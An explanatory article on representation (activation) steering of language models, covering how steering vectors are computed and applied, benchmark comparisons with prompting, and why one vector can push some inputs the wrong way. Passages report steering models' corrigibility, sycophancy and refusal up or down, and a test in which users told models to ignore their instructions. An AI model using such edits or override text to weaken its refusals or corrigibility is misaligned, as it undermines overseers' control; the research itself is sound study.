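# Representation steering of language models, and why one steering vector can fail on a varied concept

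## What is representation steering?

Representation steering is a way of changing what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, which are the values it learned in training. In most versions, researchers compute a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as honesty or politeness, and add it to the model's internal state as it produces each word. They have used this to make models more truthful and less toxic, and to increase or decrease how readily they flatter users or refuse requests. Representation steering is also called activation steering or activation engineering. "Representation engineering" is a broader term that some researchers use to include methods that change the weights.

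Steering is also a way to test how a model works internally. If adding a direction labelled "honesty" makes the model's answers more honest, the direction plays some causal part in producing them and is not merely correlated with honest answers.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. The list that represents one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, the small model used in several early steering experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large models. All activations at a layer have the same length, so we can add, subtract and average them entry by entry. We can also picture each one as a point in activation space,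 which has one dimension per entry. A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which to change the entries.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which a layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + what the layer computed

Part of each layer is attention, which moves information from one token to another through several parallel units called attention heads. The rest of the layer works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. At any depth, the stream holds the token's original list plus everything that earlier layers have added, and whatever enters it persists unless a later layer removes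 it. Adding a vector is a natural way to intervene because every layer also adds to the stream, and later layers take in the added vector along with everything else.

To predict the next token, the model uses the last token's activation from the final layer. It scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that activation with a vector it stores for the token (multiply entry by entry, then sum). It then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of token y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's vector. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Editing an activation therefore changes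 the probabilities of the next token, at each step of generation.

### The difference in means and the additive edit

The usual recipe starts with contrast sets: two sets of texts, one that shows a concept and one that does not. For honesty, these might be answers written under an instruction to be honest and answers written under an instruction to lie. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

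v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

This v is the difference in means, the most common kind of steering vector. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, give the standard form of the calculation, in which the sets are harmless and harmful prompts and the subtraction happens separately at each layer. There are other ways to find a direction, but the edit that follows is mostly the same. While the model writes, its activation x becomes

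x ← x + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number the user picks. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative α away from it; at zero the model is back to normal.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two texts with the concept have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two texts without it have (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The difference in means is v = (3, 0). If a new text has the activation (0, 5), steering it at α = 0.5 adds (1.5, 0), which gives (1.5, 5).

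The second entry did not change because its average is the same in both contrast sets. It varies between 1 and 3 from text to text, but it varies in the same way in both sets, so subtracting the averages cancels it. Contrast sets are used to cancel this kind of variation. The entry might encode the topic or the length of the sentence. If the texts with the concept had also been longer on average, v would have included length as well as the concept.

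The edit changes the probabilities of words. If (0, 5) is a final activation and the model's vocabulary has two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), the words score 0 and 1 before steering, so the first has a probability of about 27%. After steering they score 1.5 and 1, and the first word's probability is about 62%. Real edits are usually made in a middle layer. Later layers then transform the shifted activation, which makes the effect on particular words much harder to predict.

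### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If so, an activation's position along that direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present, and moving the activation forward or backward along it strengthens or weakens the concept.

The idea that models represent concepts as directions is older than steering. Around 2013, researchers working with word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for single words, found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to neural networks in general and offered a reason to expect it. Most of a network's computation is linear, and a later layer can pick out a concept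 in one step if the concept is a direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Steering doesn't need the strong version, but it does need the steered concept to behave linearly at the layer being edited. The version closest to this requirement is one the survey credits to Park and colleagues. It covers all pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and it includes the claim that adding a steering vector changes that concept. Covering all such pairs makes it a demanding condition. The survey also notes that steering papers mostly take the hypothesis as a working assumption, while a separate body of work tests it.

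### What steering needs, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting means putting instructions or examples in the text the model receives. It requires only the ability to send text, but small changes in wording can change the model's output, and a hostile user can write text that overrides the instructions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. It requires data and computing power, produces a different model for each purpose, and can accidentally undo safety training.

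Steering requires access to the model's activations, so people who can use a model only through a chat window can't do it. It also requires contrast sets, though these can be small. But it leaves the weights unchanged, and the user has to store only one vector. An operator can also switch the edit on or off and change its strength from one request to the next, as Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers.

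Computing a steering vector takes little time or hardware. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed one for a Llama 2 chat model in under five minutes on one graphics processor, because the calculation only runs the model forwards. Fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors. The researchers also combined steering with prompting. One of their multiple-choice tests measured corrigibility, here the model's readiness to accept changes that its developers propose. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 on its own, 0.79 with an instruction to be corrigible, 0.83 with the steering vector and 0.93 with both. On the same sort of test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the steering vector was meant to raise the score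 but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Researchers disagree about whether steering controls behaviour better than prompting. Wehner and colleagues tallied the comparisons in the literature and concluded that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. But Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), citing comparisons from 2025, write in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering still struggles to beat prompting. To find out why, they recorded activations for the same response with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set from the other to isolate the prompt's effect. In a Llama model prompted to be sycophantic, the prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a constant steering vector shifts them equally at every token where it is applied. Given this evidence, it is safer to choose plain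 steering because it takes little compute and is adjustable than to count on it being stronger than a good prompt.

### Early history

By 2016, researchers had found that shifting an image generator's internal values in a certain direction added a smile to a face. For text, Dathathri and colleagues in 2020 used a separate classifier to shift a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute, and Subramani and colleagues in 2022 searched for vectors that made a frozen model produce particular sentences. Both methods needed a new optimisation for each case. Computing the vector by subtraction instead of optimisation made steering popular.

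Two groups did this independently in 2023. In June, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) published *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making models more truthful. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads to find the heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Then they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the model less helpful, so they had to tune the strength.

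In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their contrast sets had one text each. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation, and added the scaled difference to the residual stream while the model read a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, and the steered model with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

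*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) gave the field one of its names. It divided the field into reading (finding the direction that goes with a concept) and control (using that direction to change behaviour). It also covered many more concepts, including honesty, emotion, fairness and power-seeking.

Contrastive activation addition followed in December 2023, with a conference version in 2024, and it is close to what most people now mean by steering. Panickssery and colleagues replaced Turner's single pair with hundreds to average out the noise. Each pair was one multiple-choice question ending in two different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They averaged the differences in activations within the pairs, which gives the same vector as subtracting one side's average from the other's. They then added this vector at every token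 after the user's prompt. With the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, Llama 2 called a diet of nothing but dessert a great idea. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet on health grounds. The vector therefore changed the smaller model's answer to an open question, although it had failed on the larger model's multiple-choice test.

### One push for every input

Most later methods still build one fixed vector, often from contrasting examples, and apply it uniformly, according to *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026). *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) reports that research has focused on constructing these vectors and has left open how to judge their reliability in practical use.

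In x ← x + αv, neither α nor v depends on x, so every activation moves by the same amount. The activation (0, 5) from the example above moves by (1.5, 0), and so does (5, 3), which came from a text that already showed the concept in full. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the same strength can leave two inputs with quite different levels of the behaviour, depending on how much each had to begin with.

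The direction is fixed as well. Zou and colleagues listed this as a drawback, since the vector shifts activations in the same direction whatever the input. This can be a problem when a concept takes different forms. A slur and a veiled threat, for example, are both toxic but have little else in common, and the questions in TruthfulQA fall into 38 categories, from conspiracy theories to errors of logic. Li and colleagues found that a second direction, at right angles to their best one, still separated true answers from false ones better than chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace, a region with several independent directions.

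Averaging over such a mixture still yields a vector, but it may not point the right way for any one of the kinds in the mixture. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the same intervention can work well for one prompt or concept and fail for another. Changing the steering strength may fix some of these failures, but others may require a different direction, which a single vector cannot provide.

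## How is a steering direction found and applied?

The difference in means is the simplest steering vector, but researchers can find and apply directions in other ways. They also have to choose a layer, a token to read activations from and a steering strength. These choices can matter as much as the method. In one experiment described below, researchers tried to make a model write as someone with a particular fear. Reading activations from a different token raised the share of fears for which this worked from about 10% to about 75%.

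### Directions computed from activations

Researchers usually compute a steering direction from pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Panickssery and colleagues paired answer letters, while newer pipelines have a language model write the pairs. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 uses a short definition of a concept to write five pairs of opposed instructions and 100 questions. The model to be steered then answers every question under every instruction. This gives 500 differences in activations at each layer, and their average is the steering vector.

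The activation at an answer letter may be a poor record of the behaviour if the model's continuation contradicts that letter. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about whether to keep a find of buried gold secret. They appended the letter of the greedy answer and applied the wealth-seeking vector, but Llama 2 went on to recommend honesty. They print only this case in full, though they write that the mismatch is common, especially when the letter stands for something unethical.

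Another option is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. It can be computed from just the activations of texts that show the concept, after subtracting their average. In the earlier example with two entries per activation, these activations were (3, 1) and (5, 3). Subtracting their average leaves (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the first principal component points along the diagonal (1, 1), whereas the difference in means was (3, 0). The component reflects how the texts with the concept differ from each other, which could be in topic or length. Zou and colleagues apply the same calculation to differences between activations, which works better if the concept is the main thing that differs. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone has to check which way along it means more of the concept.

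A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of an activation with a list of weights and turns the result into a probability that the text shows the concept. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels, and the weights then serve as the steering direction. Probes need labelled texts but not pairs. They can steer poorly because training finds the direction that best separates the two sets of texts, and the model may make little use of that direction when it writes.

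Recursive feature machines swap the linear classifier for a more flexible one and then extract a direction from it. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train one at each layer on labelled prompts, in some cases only 64 of them. The classifier predicts the label of an activation from its distance to the training activations. After fitting it, they compute the gradient g of the prediction at each training activation, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. They multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average over the n examples:

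M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

They then fit the classifier again, using M to measure distance, so that directions that affect the prediction count for more. After several rounds, they take the top eigenvector of M, the direction that affects the predictions most, as the steering vector for that layer. The labels can be graded as well as yes-or-no, which let the researchers steer towards better or worse product reviews.

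A sparse autoencoder needs no labeled training data. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is active on certain texts, and a language model writes a label for it based on those texts. To steer, a user finds a feature with a suitable label and adds its direction to the model's activations. A single training run gives vectors for thousands of concepts, but the one a user wants may be missing, or its label may be inaccurate.

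### Directions trained on the model's output

Unlike these methods, gradient descent chooses the vector based on how it affects the model's output. It starts from an arbitrary vector, often zero, and adjusts it in small steps to raise the steered model's probability of giving desired responses, while the model's own weights stay frozen. The simplest version needs only example responses that show the concept.

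Cao and colleagues use preferences instead, in a method they call bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). Each training example is a question with two full responses, one that shows the target behaviour (T) and one that shows its opposite (O). At each step they flip a coin to set d to 1 or −1, add dv to the activations at one layer, and compute

loss = −log σ( dβ [ log(p′(T)/p(T)) − log(p′(O)/p(O)) ] )

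Here p is the probability of a response without steering, p′ is its probability with dv added, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. When v is zero, the ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose d is 1, β is 0.1, and the vector doubles the probability of T and halves that of O. The bracket is then about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. When d is −1, T and O swap roles, so −v has to promote the opposite behaviour. Training produces a single vector that users can add or subtract.

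The division by p ties the steered model to the unsteered one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake, because people often steer towards text that the model would almost never write, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the division. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses under steering, and gives the steered response extra weight if it is unlikely under the unsteered model. For the negative direction, they remove the vector from the activations during training instead of subtracting it, using a projection explained below, and train the model to prefer the ordinary response. They used 72 pairs of responses per concept.

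The methods above need new data and a new training run for each concept. In *HyperSteer* (2025), Sun, Baskaran and colleagues trained a second language model to produce the vectors. It takes a written instruction, such as to use the syntax of C, and outputs a vector to add to the activations of the model being steered. After training on about 16,000 instructions, it could produce vectors for instructions that were not in its training data. In their best version, the second model also takes as input the steered model's activations on the user's request, so the vector varies with the request.

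### Adding, removing and rescaling

The most common edit is to add a vector at one layer, as Panickssery and colleagues did. Beaglehole and colleagues instead compute a vector for every layer and add each one at its own layer for every token. Each layer after the first therefore receives activations that the earlier edits have shifted.

An edit can also target individual attention heads instead of a whole layer. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of the heads that best separated true answers from false ones. This requires a probe for every head, and the choice of heads is another setting to tune.

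Subtracting a fixed vector can take too much of a concept out of one activation and too little out of another. Projection removes exactly what is there. If u is a direction of length 1, the dot product u·x measures how far the activation x extends along it, and the edit is

x ← x − u(u·x)

If u = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction for sentiment, a glowing film review with activation (5, 5) has u·x = 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7u, which is (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is 0. A milder review at (5, 0) has u·x = 3 and ends at (3.2, −2.4), also with a dot product of 0. The edit removes the difference between the reviews along u, though later layers might still recover sentiment from other directions. Zero is not necessarily neutral. If neutral reviews average 2 along u, the edit makes every review look slightly negative. The RePS version removes the projection only when u·x is positive,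 so it would leave a hostile review at −2 unchanged.

*Linear-AcT* (linear activation transport) changes the spread of the activations as well as their average. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. The method treats each entry of the activation separately and replaces its value a with ωa + β, where ω rescales and β shifts. To find ω and β, they collect the entry's values on source texts (say, toxic ones) and target texts (non-toxic ones), sort both lists, pair the values in order, smallest with smallest, and fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares.

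Suppose one entry takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on the source texts and 5, 7 and 9 on the matching target texts. The averages are 2 and 7. The slope ω is the sum of the products of each source deviation from its average and the matching target deviation, divided by the sum of the squared source deviations, which gives (2 + 0 + 2)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 2. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared target deviations, which would give a slope of 0.5 and would not produce the target values.) Then β = 7 − 2 × 2 = 3, and the map sends 1, 2 and 3 to 5, 7 and 9. A difference in means would add 5 to each value and give 6, 7 and 8, which have the same average as the target values but half their spread.

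A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves toward its target, with λ = 1 moving it all the way. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer, running the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next. When removing a concept, they leave values outside the range seen in the source texts unchanged, because the map is least reliable there.

In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, adding rescaling barely improved on shifting alone. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, gave toxic continuations 4.17% of the time. *Linear-AcT* cut this to 0.56%, and shifting alone, fitted layer by layer in the same way, cut it to 0.54%. On the TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B went from 25.5% correct to 33.2% with rescaling and 32.9% without. Rescaling did make the strength easier to set. When the researchers steered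 Gemma towards chosen topics, *Linear-AcT* again worked best near λ = 1, but the plain shift needed about 2.5. Their version of Li and colleagues' method needed a strength of 8 to reduce toxicity in Gemma, 3 to reduce it in Llama, and 2 for truthfulness in either model. A straight-line map assumes that the values of an entry form one cluster. Rodríguez and colleagues note that several clusters would need a curved map, which they leave for later work.

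### Choosing the layer and the token

Many studies steer every concept at the same one or two layers. Robertson and colleagues tested whether this is reasonable, using 20 concepts and three models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They steered with a single direction, which their title calls "Rank-1". For each concept, they looked for the combination of layer and strength that got the best score from a language-model judge, which rated how clearly the concept came through and how coherent the text was.

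The layers that worked best differed from concept to concept, but they were partly predictable before any steering. At each layer, the researchers took the 500 differences in activations at the last token of the prompt and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of them. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a high average means that the examples agree on a direction. Steering worked more often at layers with high agreement. An automated search over all layers needed 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of the best score it would find. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced this to 8.2 trials. The best score hardly changed in most cases, but it fell noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points out of 100.

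Robertson and colleagues conclude that a good single direction often exists for concepts that look hard to steer, and that the difficulty is finding the right layer and strength for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because their data show lower best scores for concepts whose direction changes more from question to question.

Researchers must choose which token's activation to use when computing the vector and which tokens to add the vector to. Turner and colleagues added it to tokens at the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues added it to every token after the prompt, and many later researchers added it to every token.

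The choice of token from which to compute a steering vector matters a great deal. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this choice on 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. Half of their prompts began with a prefix that invoked the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of a reply in chat models: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The researchers used recursive feature machines on Llama 3.1 8B to compute vectors from each of the four tokens in turn, and kept everything else the same.

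Steering with the closing marker, which earlier work had used, succeeded for 99% of moods but only 10% of fears. Steering with the opening marker succeeded for 73% of moods and 75% of fears. Across all the concepts, the success rate was 49.3% with the closing marker and 61.3% with the opening marker. Testing only the closing marker would have suggested that models have no usable direction for most fears.

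Trying every combination of tokens and layers would take far too long, so Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention, which assigns each token a set of weights over the tokens before it. At each layer, they picked the token that put the most weight on the prefix, reasoning that it had taken in the most information about the concept. This raised the success rate to 78.2%, 29 points higher than with the closing marker. A better fixed choice of token could have provided 12 of those points, and the rest came from letting the token vary by layer.

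They also changed the labels. A prefix about a fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky, yet the usual method labels both prompts 1, as full examples of the concept. They replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the prefix, and success rose above 90%. Finally, they scored layers by how often attention to the prefix was higher than chance would produce, and used the scores to choose which layers to steer. The full method succeeded for about 95% of the concepts on the 8-billion-parameter model. Choosing layers can't have contributed much to that figure, since steering all the layers worked best in this model.

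In Llama 3.1 8B, layer scores were highest from roughly layer 5 to layer 20 of 32, which fits the common advice to steer in the middle layers. In larger models, only a small share of layers scored high, towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in the Qwen models. For personas and lovers of places, Llama 3.3 70B had two bands of high scores, at layers 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. A layer that works in one model may therefore not work well in another.

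### Strength, angle and length

A steering vector has no visible effect if it is too weak, but if it is too strong, the model ignores the request or writes nonsense. Researchers usually try a range of strengths and keep the one that works best. The same strength can have quite different effects at different layers or in different models, because activations differ in length.

Adding a steering vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation, and the same steering strength changes a short activation more than a long one. For example, adding 1.5 times the direction (1, 0) to the activation (0, 5) gives (1.5, 5), which turns it by about 17 degrees and makes it 4% longer. Adding the same amount to (0, 1) gives (1.5, 1), which turns it by 56 degrees and makes it 80% longer.

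Some newer methods avoid the change in length by rotating the activation towards the steering direction. These methods rely on the assumption that a concept is encoded in an activation's direction and not its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this assumption on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained linear probes on the original activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Scaling barely changed the probes' accuracy, and the probes trained on lengths did little better than guessing, so the assumption holds for these concepts.

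It doesn't follow that the length should stay fixed. To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva used an edit with one setting for each:

y = βr(γu + √(1 − γ²)·w)

In this formula, r is the activation's original length, u is the steering direction, and w is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to u. Both u and w have length 1. γ is the cosine similarity between the steered activation and u, so it fixes the angle between them, and β multiplies the length. When β = 1, the edit is a pure rotation. The experiments used a constant γ and values of β from 0.9 to 1.2.

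Changing β had little effect on how strongly the text expressed the concept, but at high γ it had a large effect on fluency. Modest increases in length lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, by a factor of up to 1.8. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. That was the largest value tried, so the best value may be higher. Ordinary addition lengthens activations automatically. For example, an activation that starts at right angles to u has to become 40% longer to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 with u. This may be why rotation, which was meant to be gentler, damaged fluency more than addition when both aimed for the same large angle.

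Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation has limited room, so a strong concept crowds out the rest of the context unless the activation grows, but they don't test this hypothesis directly. They steered every model only at three-quarters of its depth, so the best β might differ at other layers.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

Until 2025, most researchers tested their own method on a few concepts they chose themselves, which made methods hard to compare. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the main methods on the same task, using two fixed layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of a published sparse autoencoder. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

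To test a method, the steered model is given ten everyday instructions per concept, and a language model grades each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or 0 if any grade is 0. A fluent response full of the concept that ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, and grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. For each concept, 14 steering strengths are tried on five of the instructions, and the reported results use the best one on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

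Later papers reused the benchmark, so their results can go in the same table. All scores are out of 2. The column headings give the model and the layer, and each column has its own 500 concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| HyperSteer, instructions seen in training | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |
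| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| First principal component | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

In the original AxBench comparison, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Only one steering method came close, the AxBench team's own ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to detect and produce the concept at the same time. Difference in means came next, far behind.

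Probes came last at steering even though they were among the best methods at recognising concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.940 at telling texts with a concept from texts without it, and the difference in means scored 0.942. A direction can detect a concept very well and still do almost nothing when added. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they recognised a concept made steering slightly worse.

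AxBench also found that, with every method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept became more prominent and then faded as strength increased, while in the later layers it mostly kept becoming more prominent.

AxBench may understate how well simple steering works. Many of its concepts are narrow, such as terms related to apple trees, because automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features tend to describe particular words. Such concepts are easy to ask for in a prompt. The contrast sets were also poorly matched. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that showed the concept, while the Gemma models wrote the ones that did not, in response to different instructions. The difference in means may therefore have included differences in the models' writing styles. Robertson and colleagues say that steering at fixed layers is a further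 handicap, although AxBench did tune the steering strength for each concept.

Better training has since closed part of the gap with prompting. A single vector trained with RePS beat prompting in one of the four columns and the difference in means in all of them. Most of the improvement seems to have come from how Wu, Yu and colleagues ran the training, including a careful search over settings and the use of many different strengths, rather than from the new objective. They also trained vectors in the simplest way, by raising the probability of example responses, and these averaged 0.65 over the four columns, against 0.72 for RePS. AxBench had scored 0.03 with much the same method. BiPO did badly in this comparison, perhaps because it is tied to the unsteered model. On two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, prompting stayed ahead of RePS, by 1.49 to 1.23 and 1.55 to 1.27.

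HyperSteer scored slightly higher than prompting on steering instructions from its training set but lower on new ones, with 0.61 against 0.76 on the smaller model and 0.93 against 1.09 on the larger. A version given only the steering instruction, without the user's request, produced one fixed vector per concept. It scored lower on the training instructions, with 0.51 on the smaller model and 0.75 on the larger.

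Steering vectors worked better than system prompts when users tried to override them. Wu, Yu and colleagues wrote 20 rules about what a model must not do and enforced them either with a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) or by steering against the forbidden behaviour. They then had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma 3 12B, the RePS vector scored 0.87 out of 2, and the system prompt scored 0.43 in the better of two placements. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.28. Larger models follow instructions more readily, including instructions to disregard the system prompt, but a user's message can't remove a steering vector.

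## Why does the same vector work on one input and fail on another?

Benchmark scores for steering are averages over many inputs. A vector can have a good average even if it has no effect on some inputs and steers the model away from the concept on others. Early steering papers mostly reported only averages. When researchers began measuring the effect on each input in 2024, they found that steering often made the intended behaviour less likely.

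### How steerability is measured

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the method of Panickssery and colleagues on questions with two possible answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. The difference between the logits of the two answer tokens, which are their scores before the model turns them into probabilities, shows how far the model leans towards the behaviour:

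m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

They steered each question at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line through the seven values of m. Steerability is the slope of this line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope simplifies to

s = Σ αᵢ m(αᵢ) / Σ αᵢ²

where m(αᵢ) is the logit difference at strength αᵢ. The steerability of a dataset is the same slope, calculated from the average of m over all its questions.

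Suppose we steer two questions at strengths −1, 0 and 1. The first has logit differences of −1, 1 and 2, so its steerability is (1 + 0 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The second has 3, 2.5 and 2, so its steerability is (−3 + 0 + 2)/2 = −0.5. The average is 0.5, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector works. On the second question, the logit difference stays positive, so the model prefers the intended answer at every strength, but steering weakens that preference. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. We call the effect "wrong-way steering", whether or not the final answer changes.

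### Wrong-way steering

The study covered 40 datasets, most of them drawn from questions that a language model wrote to test other models' opinions, personality and attitudes to risk. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. In every dataset, steerability varied a lot from question to question. It was negative for some questions, meaning the vector moved the model's answers the wrong way, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions.

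The shape of the spread differed too. For willingness to accept a new goal that is neither better nor worse than the old one, most questions clustered around a fairly high steerability. Questions about short-sightedness, such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week, formed two clusters, and the median fell between them, where there were hardly any questions. Tan and colleagues report that this two-cluster pattern is more common in datasets with low steerability, and that one of the clusters sometimes has negative steerability.

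Part of the spread came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour. The answers were labelled A and B, and in many datasets they were also "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that each label stood for the behaviour equally often, which should cancel the labels out of the steering vector. Steering still worked better when the behaviour had a particular label. That label was B in the dataset on accepting a neutral goal and A in one of the datasets on self-awareness. "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No".

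This differs from a model's ordinary tendency to favour one letter, which shifts m by the same amount at every strength. That tendency leaves the slope unchanged, so correcting for it would not help. The labels explained much of the variation in steerability between questions in some datasets but little in others. Tan and colleagues did not find out what caused the remaining variation.

People often apply vectors to prompts that differ from the ones used to compute them. To test how this affects steering, the researchers added sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", to the system prompt or the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly stayed easy. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means that the datasets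 kept the same order. But steering became weaker on average, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors also transferred somewhat less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but they are a concern for anyone who wants to use steering to make a model do something it rarely does.

### Why the dataset matters more than the model

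The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, even though the models differ in size, design and training data. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones. Tan and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B with the first two models and found high correlations between every pair. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

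Each dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions about it, and this result doesn't show which of the two makes a dataset hard to steer. Models in general may not represent the behaviour as a single direction, or the questions may be poor. Tan and colleagues suggest both explanations, and add that a hard dataset may contain several behaviours under one name. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that these datasets need a different layer, by searching all the layers again for the worst datasets. The best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

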